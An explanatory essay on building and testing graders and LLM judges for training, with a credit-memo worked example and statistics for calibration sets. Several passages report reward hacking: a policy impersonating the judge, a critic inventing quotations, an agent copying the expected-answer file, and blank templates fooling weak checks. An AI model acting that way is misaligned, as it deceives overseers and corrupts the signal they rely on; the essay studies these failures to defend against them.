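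Two experts who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they don't read the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of outputs on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that of 100 outputs both experts pass 60, both fail 20, and they split on 20. They agree on 80%. If the splits go each way equally often, each expert passes 70 outputs. By chance they would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so pₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. (If the same expert is the lenient one in every split, kappa is 0.55.)

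The same 80% agreement can mean very different things, depending on how many outputs are bad.

| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 0.05 |

In the last row, each expert fails 12 outputs, but they agree on only two of them. These labels would be almost useless for identifying bad outputs, and a developer who looked only at the 80% agreement would not notice.

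Physicians' agreement on HealthBench is nearer the middle of this range. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a response met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders, and marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements. If every case had exactly two graders, these figures would give a kappa of about 0.36.

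Most of the variation in the labels (81.8%) came from how particular physicians judged particular cases. The criterion accounted for another 15.8%. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4%, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh or careless physicians don't explain the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagree about borderline ones. This is partly circular, because they measured a response's quality by the same physicians' verdicts. Their more useful finding is that missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer can therefore prevent some disagreement by adding missing context and clarifying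 the wording of prompts before the experts see them, though these problems explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Getting a second label only for contentious cases would save money, but these cases are hard to recognise in advance. A statistical model using features such as length and wording ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models based on the full text did no better than guessing.

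### What a single label hides

If ten physicians read two answers, and all ten pass the first but only six pass the second, a majority vote records both as "correct". A grader's error in failing the second answer then counts as much as failing the first, although four of the ten physicians also failed the second.

Keeping the individual votes lets the developer give the second answer a score of 0.6, or mark it as disputed and send similar answers to an expert. With only two labels per output, however, the developer will miss many disputes. If 60% of physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will agree about it 52% of the time (36% both pass, 16% both fail).

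Collecting more labels reveals disagreement among experts but doesn't resolve it. HealthBench attributes part of the disagreement to differences in risk tolerance. One physician might send a patient with mild chest pain to hospital at once while another arranges a test for the next morning, even if they agree on all the medical facts. Someone has to decide how cautious the model should be, and taking a majority vote settles this without anyone noticing.

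Disagreement also makes it harder to interpret a comparison between graders and experts. GPT-4.1 agreed with HealthBench's physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time in both cases. Similar agreement rates don't show that the grader is as good as a physician, because different physicians make different mistakes, while a grader tends to repeat its own, which makes its mistakes easier to exploit.

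### Judges that agree with one another

Because expert labels are expensive and uncertain, a developer may prefer to check one LLM judge against another. Prasad and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether AI agents had engaged in reward hacking. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On one of the three tasks, where both judges found little hacking, they agreed on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52.

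The researchers also collected 31 human labels, mostly for difficult runs. After they excluded unclear verdicts, 25 runs remained. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of those 23 (78%).

These figures don't give the judges' overall accuracy, because the researchers picked hard cases on purpose. The judges agreed on 1,177 runs in all. If the five mismatches were their only shared errors, they would be right on 99.6% of those runs. If all runs were as difficult as the chosen ones, they would be right on about 78%. Only human labels for a random sample of runs could narrow this down. (The paper doesn't claim otherwise, and calls the exercise a targeted audit.)

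Rubrics that models write for themselves can go wrong in the same way, as *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows with an experiment on grading reports.

A model's draft rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. To repair it, the model wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and revised the rubric wherever a judge disagreed. The judge agreed with the intended verdicts on 71 or 72 reports in every round, yet after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of correct reports. Labels from outside this process exposed the mistake immediately, which was that the rubric and the test reports both treated advice on fixing the problem as part of a good report, although the real standard didn't require it.

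*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, concludes that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation. If all the judges rate fluent answers above accurate ones, adding another layer of judges can strengthen that bias.

### Mistakes that experts share

People have common preferences too. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who judged chatbots' answers over several rounds. They tended to find answers with more sources more credible, without checking whether the sources were real or relevant, and in one case valued apparent effort and length above factual accuracy. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

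Having two experts label each output doesn't catch an error that both make. Suppose 10 of 100 bad outputs are so well written that both experts pass them, and the grader passes the same ten and fails the rest. Its false-accept rate is 0 out of 90 when measured against the labels, but the real rate is 10 out of 100, and training will favour those ten outputs.

Training can also make the problem worse, since a policy that learns from human ratings is rewarded for whatever persuades the raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that such training can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs. Labels collected before training can't show how persuasive the policy will become, and experts who later check its outputs may miss more errors than they did at the start.

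Even reference answers that experts have checked can be wrong. The benchmark in the *RubricCraft* study includes a finished workbook for each task, which Hasanbeig and colleagues assumed experts had built and checked. They had language models audit 19 rubrics that had changed only when the system used attempts from three solvers, and the audit judged the reference workbook to be wrong in 11 of them. The error rate across the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because these 19 were cases where the solvers' attempts had raised doubts.

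The audit suggests a cheap way to find bad labels, which is to have the experts recheck an output when several strong models disagree with its label. The models shouldn't change the label. Four of the 19 repairs made the rubric worse, and some of the harm came from accepting a mistake that all three solvers had made.

### Critiques and debate

Experts might miss fewer errors if another model argued against each output. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in training, with a language model as the judge. A solver based on Gemini 2.5 Flash answered mathematics problems, and a copy of it, the critic, argued that each solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to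 measure the results.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact answer checking | 77.3% |

The critic's effect after the peak matters more than its small gain in peak accuracy. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate, and the policy's own accuracy fell while its reward rose. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. That stability would be valuable in a field without an answer key, where the developer can't tell when to stop training.

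The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, and it often objected to ambiguities in the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy.

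None of this establishes that a critic would help a physician or a compliance officer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjects that, unlike mathematics, lack definite answers. They report that early debates between people didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy, and that later work found skilled human debaters helped but GPT-4 debaters did not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used debate to label outputs without training the debaters, and it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

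*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge to judge. The researchers recorded the judges' beliefs before each debate, so that prior knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of the debate. People corrected their judgements but weaker models didn't, and less confident judges gained more. If this holds beyond ten discoveries, results from model judges may underestimate how much debate can help people.

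The same precaution would work for a calibration set. Each expert labels an output alone, then reads the critique and labels it again, and the developer keeps both labels. When the two labels differ, someone else with access to the original documents can take more time to check whether the critique led the expert to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer.

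## How is a grader built from the labels and tested before training?

Suppose a bank wants to train a model to write credit memos, which tell its lending committee whether a borrower has kept to the terms of its loan and, if not, what the bank should do. In one case, the loan agreement limits debt to 3.5 times yearly earnings. The borrower owes $90 million and earned $24 million, so its ratio is 3.75 and it is in breach. It also made $3 million by selling a warehouse, but the agreement excludes such sales from earnings. A memo that wrongly counts the sale would give a ratio of 3.33 and report no breach.

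The bank has 300 memos written by several models, five for each of 60 borrowers. Two credit officers have marked every memo pass or fail and written down why. The developer has to turn these labels into a grader.

### From reasons to criteria

The developer groups reasons that name the same fault and rewrites each group as a question with a yes-or-no answer.

| Officer's reason | Criterion | Who decides |
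|---|---|---|
| "Counts the warehouse sale as earnings" | The debt ratio uses the agreement's definition of earnings | Code |
| "The table doesn't add up" | Every total equals the sum of its rows | Code |
| "Over the limit, but says they comply" | The conclusion follows from the memo's own ratio | Judge |
| "Chart shows a loss as a gain" | The charts agree with the accounts | Judge that can see images |
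| "You have to read to page four to find out" | The first paragraph gives the conclusion | Judge |
| "Lets them off and asks for nothing" | If the borrower is in breach, the memo recommends a response with conditions | Judge |

The memos that passed show what the officers don't require. If a draft criterion asks for page references and the officers passed 40 memos without any, the criterion should be removed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls such requirements phantom criteria. In one of the paper's tasks, a user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers. A model-written rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so an agent that had done what the user asked scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the extra requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

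The third criterion refers to the memo's own ratio so that a memo doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. The last criterion applies only to borrowers in breach, and the grader leaves it out of the total for other borrowers. This condition has to be a fact about the borrower. If the criterion applied only when the memo recommended a response, the policy could avoid being graded on it by recommending nothing.

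### Code where possible, a judge for the rest

Code can recompute the ratio from the accounts, but it also has to find the ratio in the memo. Searching the whole text for "3.75" is risky. *Who Grades the Graders?*, a Scale AI blog post (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), describes checks that give full marks to an unstructured dump of numbers as long as it includes the right one. The developer could tell the model to put the ratio in a labelled row of a summary table and have the code read only that row, but this would wrongly fail some good memos that put the ratio elsewhere. A language model could instead extract the figure for the code to compare, though it would occasionally misread the memo.

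For the other criteria, the developer writes a prompt for an LLM judge. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source tool, sends the judge one criterion per call so that its verdict on one doesn't affect its verdict on another, and allows a "cannot assess" verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the tool on students' answers to four chemistry exam questions, which human graders had marked on 27 yes-or-no criteria. On 819 held-out decisions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time with instructions alone and 80.7% with five marked examples added to the prompt. Adding the examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong.

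Fine-tuning a model on the labels can do better. In earlier work on the same exam answers, a small language model fine-tuned on the training set reached 86.8%. But that set held about 1,000 marked answers, more than most teams can get from specialists.

The choice of judge may matter more than the details of the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on a set of chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels in 60.4% of decisions, GPT-5.4-nano in 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 19.4%. Removing the examples from the prompt changed these figures by less than three percentage points. They ran each setting only once, and a language model wrote the reference labels.

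After choosing a judge, the developer runs it on the labelled memos, reads the officers' reasons wherever its output differs from their labels, and revises the prompt. If the judge accepts "leverage warrants monitoring" as a statement that the borrower is in breach, for example, the developer adds to the prompt that the memo must say outright that the ratio exceeds the limit, then runs the judge again.

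### Keeping some labels locked away

Each revision fits the grader more closely to the memos the developer has read, and some of that fit does not carry over to other memos. If three memos failed because of the warehouse sale, an instruction to fail any memo that mentions a warehouse would match the labels but be useless for the next borrower. To detect this overfitting, the developer divides the memos by borrower before starting work.

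| Part | Borrowers | Memos | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 30 | 150 | Writing criteria, revising prompts, training weights |
| Comparison | 10 | 50 | Choosing between versions |
| Locked | 20 | 100 | One final measurement |

The locked part also has to be kept out of comparisons between versions, because choosing the best of many versions also fits the grader to the labels used to compare them. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a prompt, each of which would agree with the officers on exactly 80% of all possible memos. On a sample of 100 memos, their scores will vary by about four points either way. If these variations are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 87% on average, although it is no better than the others.

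Judges' results also vary from run to run. When Rosset and colleagues repeated runs with identical prompts, agreement with their labels ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.71, so chance variation could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

Rao and Callison-Burch admit to this kind of reuse in their own reinforcement learning experiment. They tested a policy on the same 81 prompts at ten points in training and reported the best result, a rise in average score from 0.756 to 0.795. When they generated new responses and had another judge grade them, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance.

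OpenAI's guide recommends adding edge cases to the grader's test set as they turn up and changing the prompt to handle them. This is a good way to stop old mistakes from coming back. But once the developer has changed the prompt to handle a case, that case no longer measures how the grader handles unfamiliar memos.

A judge with trained weights can memorise far more than a prompt can hold, so it needs more varied tests. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained judges to pick the one correct program from a list without running any of them. The labels came from executing the programs, which made it practical to label 50,000 training examples. The paper then tested the judges on other programming problems, using four sets: programs like those in training, programs by stronger models, wrong programs that still passed 70 to 90% of their test cases, and programs altered to mislead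 a judge. Reasoning before the verdict mattered most for the largest models, especially on the wrong programs that passed most of their test cases. An average over all four sets would have hidden this. The bank's developer can likewise report separate results for memos by stronger models and for memos with a single subtle error.

### Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tuned graders on a small labelled set. OpenAI wanted a chat model to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing safe ones. The researchers broke a written policy into statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". They generated 518 conversations to cover the range of cases, labelled by hand which statements held in each, and revised the judge model's prompts until its verdicts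 matched the labels.

The size of the judge made an enormous difference. Average accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest model and 93.6% for the largest. (The higher figure may flatter the judge. The paper lists 351 of the conversations as training examples and 167 as test examples, but describes tuning the prompts on all of them.)

The training reward added these verdicts to the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained on people's preferences for helpful answers:

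total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Most of the φ's are the judge's probabilities that a given statement is true, and the rest combine them into classes such as "ideal". To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts: an ideal one, flawed ones and an unacceptable one. For every pair, the fitting procedure minimised

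max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one)

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers used held-out prompts to count how often a flawed response outscored the ideal one. The reward model alone barely distinguished a perfect refusal from an unsafe answer. With the rules added, the order came out right far more often.

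After training, members of the team judged the models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human safety ratings was the safest, but it refused about one in seven safe requests. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the test because too few of the rated examples were needless refusals with low ratings. The researchers also trained a model on only 518 human-rated responses, and it did slightly worse than the rule-based one on both measures. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets, but it suggests that a few hundred labels are more useful for tuning a grader than for training a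 reward model directly.

The rules came before the labels here, and the labels tested whether the judge applied the rules correctly. That order suits a standard that its owners can write down. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use for a standard like what makes a good essay. A credit memo falls between the two because a loan agreement defines the ratio, but no document defines a sensible recommendation.

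### Expert-built and automatically built graders

A language model may be able to replace the person who writes the criteria and revises the prompts. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on a grader that reads a web-browsing agent's actions and screenshots and decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal. Rosset first developed the grader in 32 experiments over three weeks, checking each version against 140 labelled runs, and reached a kappa of about 0.7. The researchers then deleted his 2,000 lines of prompts and gave the remaining code, the design principles and the same labels to Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day.

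The paper describes this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7. After seeing the grader fail many runs for minor faults, the human developer added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording for individual cases, but when it started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them. It therefore seems sensible for a person to decide what matters and for a model to tune the details.

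This result comes from one expert and one agent, and the agent started with the expert's principles and code. The same 140 runs were used for tuning and measurement. A separate agent checked that the automatic prompts didn't contain memorised test cases, but that doesn't prevent choosing versions that scored well by chance.

For an independent test, the browser company Browserbase had annotators label 106 other runs, both before and after reading the grader's verdict. Against the labels given afterward, the expert-built grader's kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.58 and its false-accept rate rose from 1% to 8%, still far below the 60% and 40% of two older graders. Against the labels given beforehand, its kappa was only 0.39, and it failed 62% of the runs the annotators had passed.

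Annotators changed 34 of their verdicts, and 33 of those changes were towards the grader's verdict. Some changes corrected real mistakes. For example, one annotator had passed an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but this holds only for labels that annotators gave after seeing the grader's verdict. Among annotators who hadn't seen it, kappa was 0.57.

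Fully automatic graders make more false accepts if they are built without looking at the software. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a checking script for each task in three collections of computer tasks, and compared the scripts' verdicts with the collections' official checks. Their own system, VeriCUA, first explores the machine to learn where a program keeps its data, then lists the requirements and gathers evidence for each.

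| Task collection | False accepts, scripts | False accepts, VeriCUA | Runs that VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA abstains when the evidence doesn't settle whether a requirement was met. The table counts abstentions as fails, which lowers VeriCUA's false-accept rate but also makes it fail some good runs. Its rules also require it to check an agent's report of success rather than accept it as proof. It rejected about 80% of false reports.

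Sun and colleagues didn't include an expert-built grader, and the official checks they treated as the truth can be wrong. The evidence for involving an expert in building these graders therefore comes mainly from the Microsoft study.

### Known answers and identical copies

The simplest test before training is to grade outputs of known quality. A memo that both officers praised should score close to 1, and a blank page or a memo about another borrower should score 0.

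Scoring the reference answer can expose a broken grader. Shi and colleagues gave an LLM judge the reference answer to a financial memo task, and it awarded 0.5. The software that prepared the memo had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge marked the chart criteria as met while stating that it couldn't verify them. The post doesn't identify the criteria on which the memo lost points. When the researchers added a model that could read images, the reference answer's score rose to 0.98. The repaired grader also detected that a leading model had drawn a loss as a gain, and lowered that memo's score to 0.35. In the bank's grader, a verdict of "cannot assess" on a chart should alert the developer and earn no credit.

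The developer should also grade the same memo several times. Scale's production judge gave three identical copies of an output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If those copies were a group in GRPO, their advantages would be −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, so training would discourage one copy and reinforce the other two, even though their text is identical. Such noise largely cancels out over many groups, but it slows learning. Moving counts and format checks into code removes some of the noise. Taking the median of several judgements, as Rosset and colleagues do, reduces the rest, but the extra calls cost money.

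### Corrupting the key number

Testing a grader only on correct answers can reveal false rejects but not false accepts, because a grader that gives full marks to everything would also pass the test.

Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 programmatic graders for office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering. All 603 gave the reference answers a score of 1.0. For 38 of the tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make the document useless at work. None of the 38 graders failed its corrupted document.

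| Result | Graders |
|---|---|
| Missed the error and still gave 1.0 | 25 |
| Caught the error, but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7% | 13 |
| Failed the document | 0 |

The 25 had no check that depended on the number in the right way. The other 13 had one, but averaged it with so many other checks that it had little effect on the score. If a grader has 30 equally weighted checks, a wrong headline figure lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points. In training, a policy could make up for that by adding a better heading.

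The post also reports that Scale's programmatic checks agreed with its judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. This figure excludes the items that the judge failed, so it doesn't measure how often the checks accept answers they should reject.

Scale sells training data, and the 38 tasks come from its own dataset. Its recommended method starts with rubrics written by people and has experts verify what the judge receives, work that Scale can supply. But the worst result in the post concerns checks generated for Scale's own tasks, and Scale had little to gain from exaggerating it. The more serious limits are that the test made one kind of change to a few documents and that nobody trained a policy with these graders.

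The test takes the bank little effort. The developer writes a script that takes memos the officers passed, changes the ratio from 3.75 to 3.33, and checks that the score falls sharply. The script can also flip the conclusion, alter one total or reverse a bar in a chart. It should also make harmless changes, such as rewording a sentence or writing "3.75x" for "3.75", and check that they do not change the score.

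### Hard conditions beside graded scores

With equal weights, the memo that counts the warehouse sale scores 0.67 because it meets four of the six criteria. Its totals add up, its charts are accurate, its first paragraph gives a conclusion, and that conclusion follows from the memo's ratio. But the ratio is wrong, so the memo wrongly reports to the committee that the borrower has kept to its terms, and it recommends no response to the breach.

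Shi and colleagues recommend making core facts hard conditions, which an output must meet to get any score at all, and grading everything else by degrees:

score = g × weighted share of criteria met

where g is 1 if the output meets every hard condition and 0 otherwise. If the correct ratio and the matching conclusion are hard conditions, the warehouse memo scores 0. A memo that gets both right scores at least 0.33, and can earn more with a clear opening and a sensible recommendation.

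Making every criterion a hard condition would leave the model too little to learn from. OpenAI's guide advises against a plain pass-or-fail score because a gradual one shows which changes help. Shi and colleagues criticise OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer-use agents, on the same grounds. In one of its tasks, an agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. A single comparison with a reference file determines whether the agent scores 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 on this task, while two weaker ones scored 1.

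Adding hard conditions also increases false rejects. If each of five conditions wrongly rejects 3% of good memos, independently of the others, together they reject about 14%. VeriCUA limits this by requiring two separate pieces of evidence before it marks a requirement as unmet. The developer should keep the list of conditions short and choose ones that code can check reliably.

If all the memos in a group break a hard condition, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. The developer could instead give such memos a small graded score, always below that of any memo that meets the conditions, but training would then reinforce the best-presented wrong memos. Scoring them all 0 avoids this but wastes some prompts.

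Scale's post doesn't repeat the corruption test with hard conditions in place. The best evidence from training is the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where all-or-nothing groups of criteria recovered part of the lost quality.

### Trying to pass without doing the work

Finally, the developer gives a strong model the criteria and asks it to score as high as it can without analysing the accounts. The model should try submitting an empty template, copying phrases from the task, listing every number in the accounts, and sending only a heading. A heading alone fooled several judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Shi and colleagues report that blank templates and unedited input files can score over 80% when checks are weak. In another of their tasks, an agent had to produce a spreadsheet, a report and slides from the same data, and the grader gave credit for the same figures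 in all three. They merged those criteria so that each figure earned points only once.

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with the criteria. One agent asked to write two financial risk reports opened the file of expected answers and copied them. Its reports were correct, so no check of the finished text could have caught the copying. The remedy is to keep the answers where the agent can't reach them and to search its log for attempts to read them.

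After each repair, the developer reruns the earlier tests, since a stricter check may start to fail good memos. When the repairs are finished, the grader scores the 100 locked memos, only once. Suppose the officers failed 40 of them and passed 60, and the grader passes 2 of the 40 and fails 3 of the 60. Its measured false-accept and false-reject rates are both 5%. If the developer then studies the two false accepts and fixes the grader, the locked memos have been used to build it, and the officers will have to label new ones to measure the repaired grader's error rates.

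## How much confidence does a calibration set give?

The bank's grader passed 2 of the 40 bad memos in the locked set, so its measured false-accept rate is 5%. If the true rate is also 5%, the grader could easily pass none of another 40 bad memos, or four. To find out how high the true rate might be, the developer has to work out which rates could plausibly have produced 2 passes in 40.

### An upper limit on false accepts

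The simplest case is a grader that passes none of the bad outputs in the set. If its true false-accept rate is a, the chance of this happening with n bad outputs is (1 − a)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but the smallest sets, this is close to 3/n.

| Bad outputs, none of them passed | 95% upper limit on the false-accept rate |
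|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only the bad outputs count toward the upper limit on the false-accept rate, because a grader can't wrongly accept a good one. That limit is 14% for a calibration set of 2,000 outputs with 20 bad ones, but 3% for a set of 200 with 100 bad ones. Similarly, only the good outputs count toward the limit on the false-reject rate.

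Each observed mistake raises the limit. One false accept among 100 bad outputs gives a limit of 4.7% on the false-accept rate. The bank's two false accepts among 40 bad memos give 15%, so the locked set can't rule out a grader that passes one bad memo in seven. Its three false rejects among 60 good memos give a limit of 12% on the false-reject rate.

Even a 3% limit may be too high for training on hard prompts, where a small false-accept rate can still leave many wrong outputs among the accepted ones.

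The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, but the bank has five memos on each of 20 borrowers. Suppose the grader had passed none of the 40 bad memos, and those memos covered all 20 borrowers. If each memo were a separate test, the limit would be 7%. But if the grader always treats memos about the same borrower alike, there are only 20 separate tests, and the limit is 14%.

Wrong labels can make the limit invalid. In the earlier example where both experts and the grader passed the same ten bad outputs, the developer would calculate a limit of 3.3%, although the true rate is 10%. The limit also doesn't cover tricks that don't appear in the sample.

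### Correcting the pass rate

A developer also wants to know how often the policy is right. The grader's pass rate, p, is a biased answer because it includes bad outputs that passed and leaves out good ones that failed. If the error rates are known, the developer can undo the bias:

true pass rate = (p − a) / J

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, J is 0.7. If the grader passes 62% of outputs, the true rate is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

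With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than two thirds of outputs are good and too low when more are. It also understates progress, so a policy that improves from 30% to 90% correct appears to improve only from 41% to 83%.

In practice, a and b come from a limited number of labels, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance. If θ is the true pass rate, n the number of outputs that only the grader has scored, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of bad and good outputs with labels,

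variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

Suppose the grader scores 10,000 outputs, and experts label a further 200 chosen at random, finding 120 good and 80 bad. The 95% interval for the share of good outputs is then about plus or minus 6.9 percentage points. If the developer ignored the grader and counted how many of the 200 outputs the experts passed, the interval would be plus or minus 6.8 points, so the 10,000 automatic scores did not make the estimate more precise.

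Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats the labels alone. If the two error rates are equal and the grader can score unlimited outputs, J has to exceed about 0.71 even in the most favourable case, when half the outputs are good. With both error rates at 5%, the correction is better for any true pass rate between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

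### Prediction-powered inference

The same labels give a narrower interval if the developer uses them to estimate the grader's average error instead of its two error rates. This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The grader scores a large number of outputs, and the developer subtracts the average error that the grader makes on the labelled ones:

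estimate = average score − average of (score − expert's label)

In the example, the grader wrongly passes 16 of the 80 outputs labelled bad and wrongly fails 12 of the 120 labelled good. Each false accept is an error of +1 and each false reject is an error of −1, so the average error is 4/200, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 62% gives 60%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact variance of this estimate, where m is the total number of labels:

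variance = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)a + θb − (p − θ)²]/m

With 10,000 scores, the first term is tiny. In the second term, the quantity in square brackets is 0.14, compared with θ(1 − θ), or 0.24, for labels alone. The grader's error is zero on 86% of outputs, so the developer can estimate the average error more precisely than the average label. The 95% interval is plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. Without the grader, the developer would need about 333 labels to get an interval this narrow.

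The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs whose pass rate the developer wants to know. A weak grader can also make the estimate worse than the labels alone, since subtracting its errors adds noise. A tuned version avoids this by giving the automatic scores a weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average score on unlabelled outputs − average score on labelled ones)

The formula uses only the labels when λ is 0 and is the ordinary method when λ is 1. The best λ depends on how closely the scores and labels are correlated. Here it is about 0.70, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 4.9 points.

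How much each method helps depends on how good the policy is. The table applies the variance formulas to two policies with the same grader, 10,000 scored outputs and 200 randomly chosen labels.

| Method | 60% of outputs good | 10% of outputs good |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ± 6.8 points | ± 4.2 points |
| Pass-rate correction | ± 6.9 | ± 7.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.3 | ± 5.6 |
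| Tuned version | ± 4.9 | ± 3.7 |

For the weaker policy, only the tuned version beats the labels alone. Most of that policy's outputs are bad, so the grader's false accepts outnumber the few real successes.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the pass-rate correction unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that no standard method does better than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference when scores and labels are both pass or fail. In their simulations with a poor grader (J = 0.2), intervals from the pass-rate correction were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned version.

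They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to another model's, using 41 to 49 labels per comparison. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with J between about 0.14 and 0.46. The pass-rate correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, too wide for most purposes. The tuned version narrowed them to 27 to 30 points. But by the usual formula, that many labels with no judge would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak apparently added little or nothing.

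### How to divide the labels

Which outputs to label depends on what the developer wants to measure. The limit on false accepts depends only on bad outputs, so a developer who cares most about that limit should look for more of them. Prediction-powered inference, however, needs a random sample or suitable weights.

For the pass-rate correction, Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, to get a rough idea of the error rates, and then dividing the rest by the rule

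bad outputs / good outputs ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(a/b)

In the example, the rule gives 93 bad and 107 good outputs, and the interval stays at plus or minus 6.9 points. The rule matters more when good outputs are rare. For the policy that is right 10% of the time, it gives 158 bad and 42 good outputs, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 8.2 points, from 10.2 with an even split.

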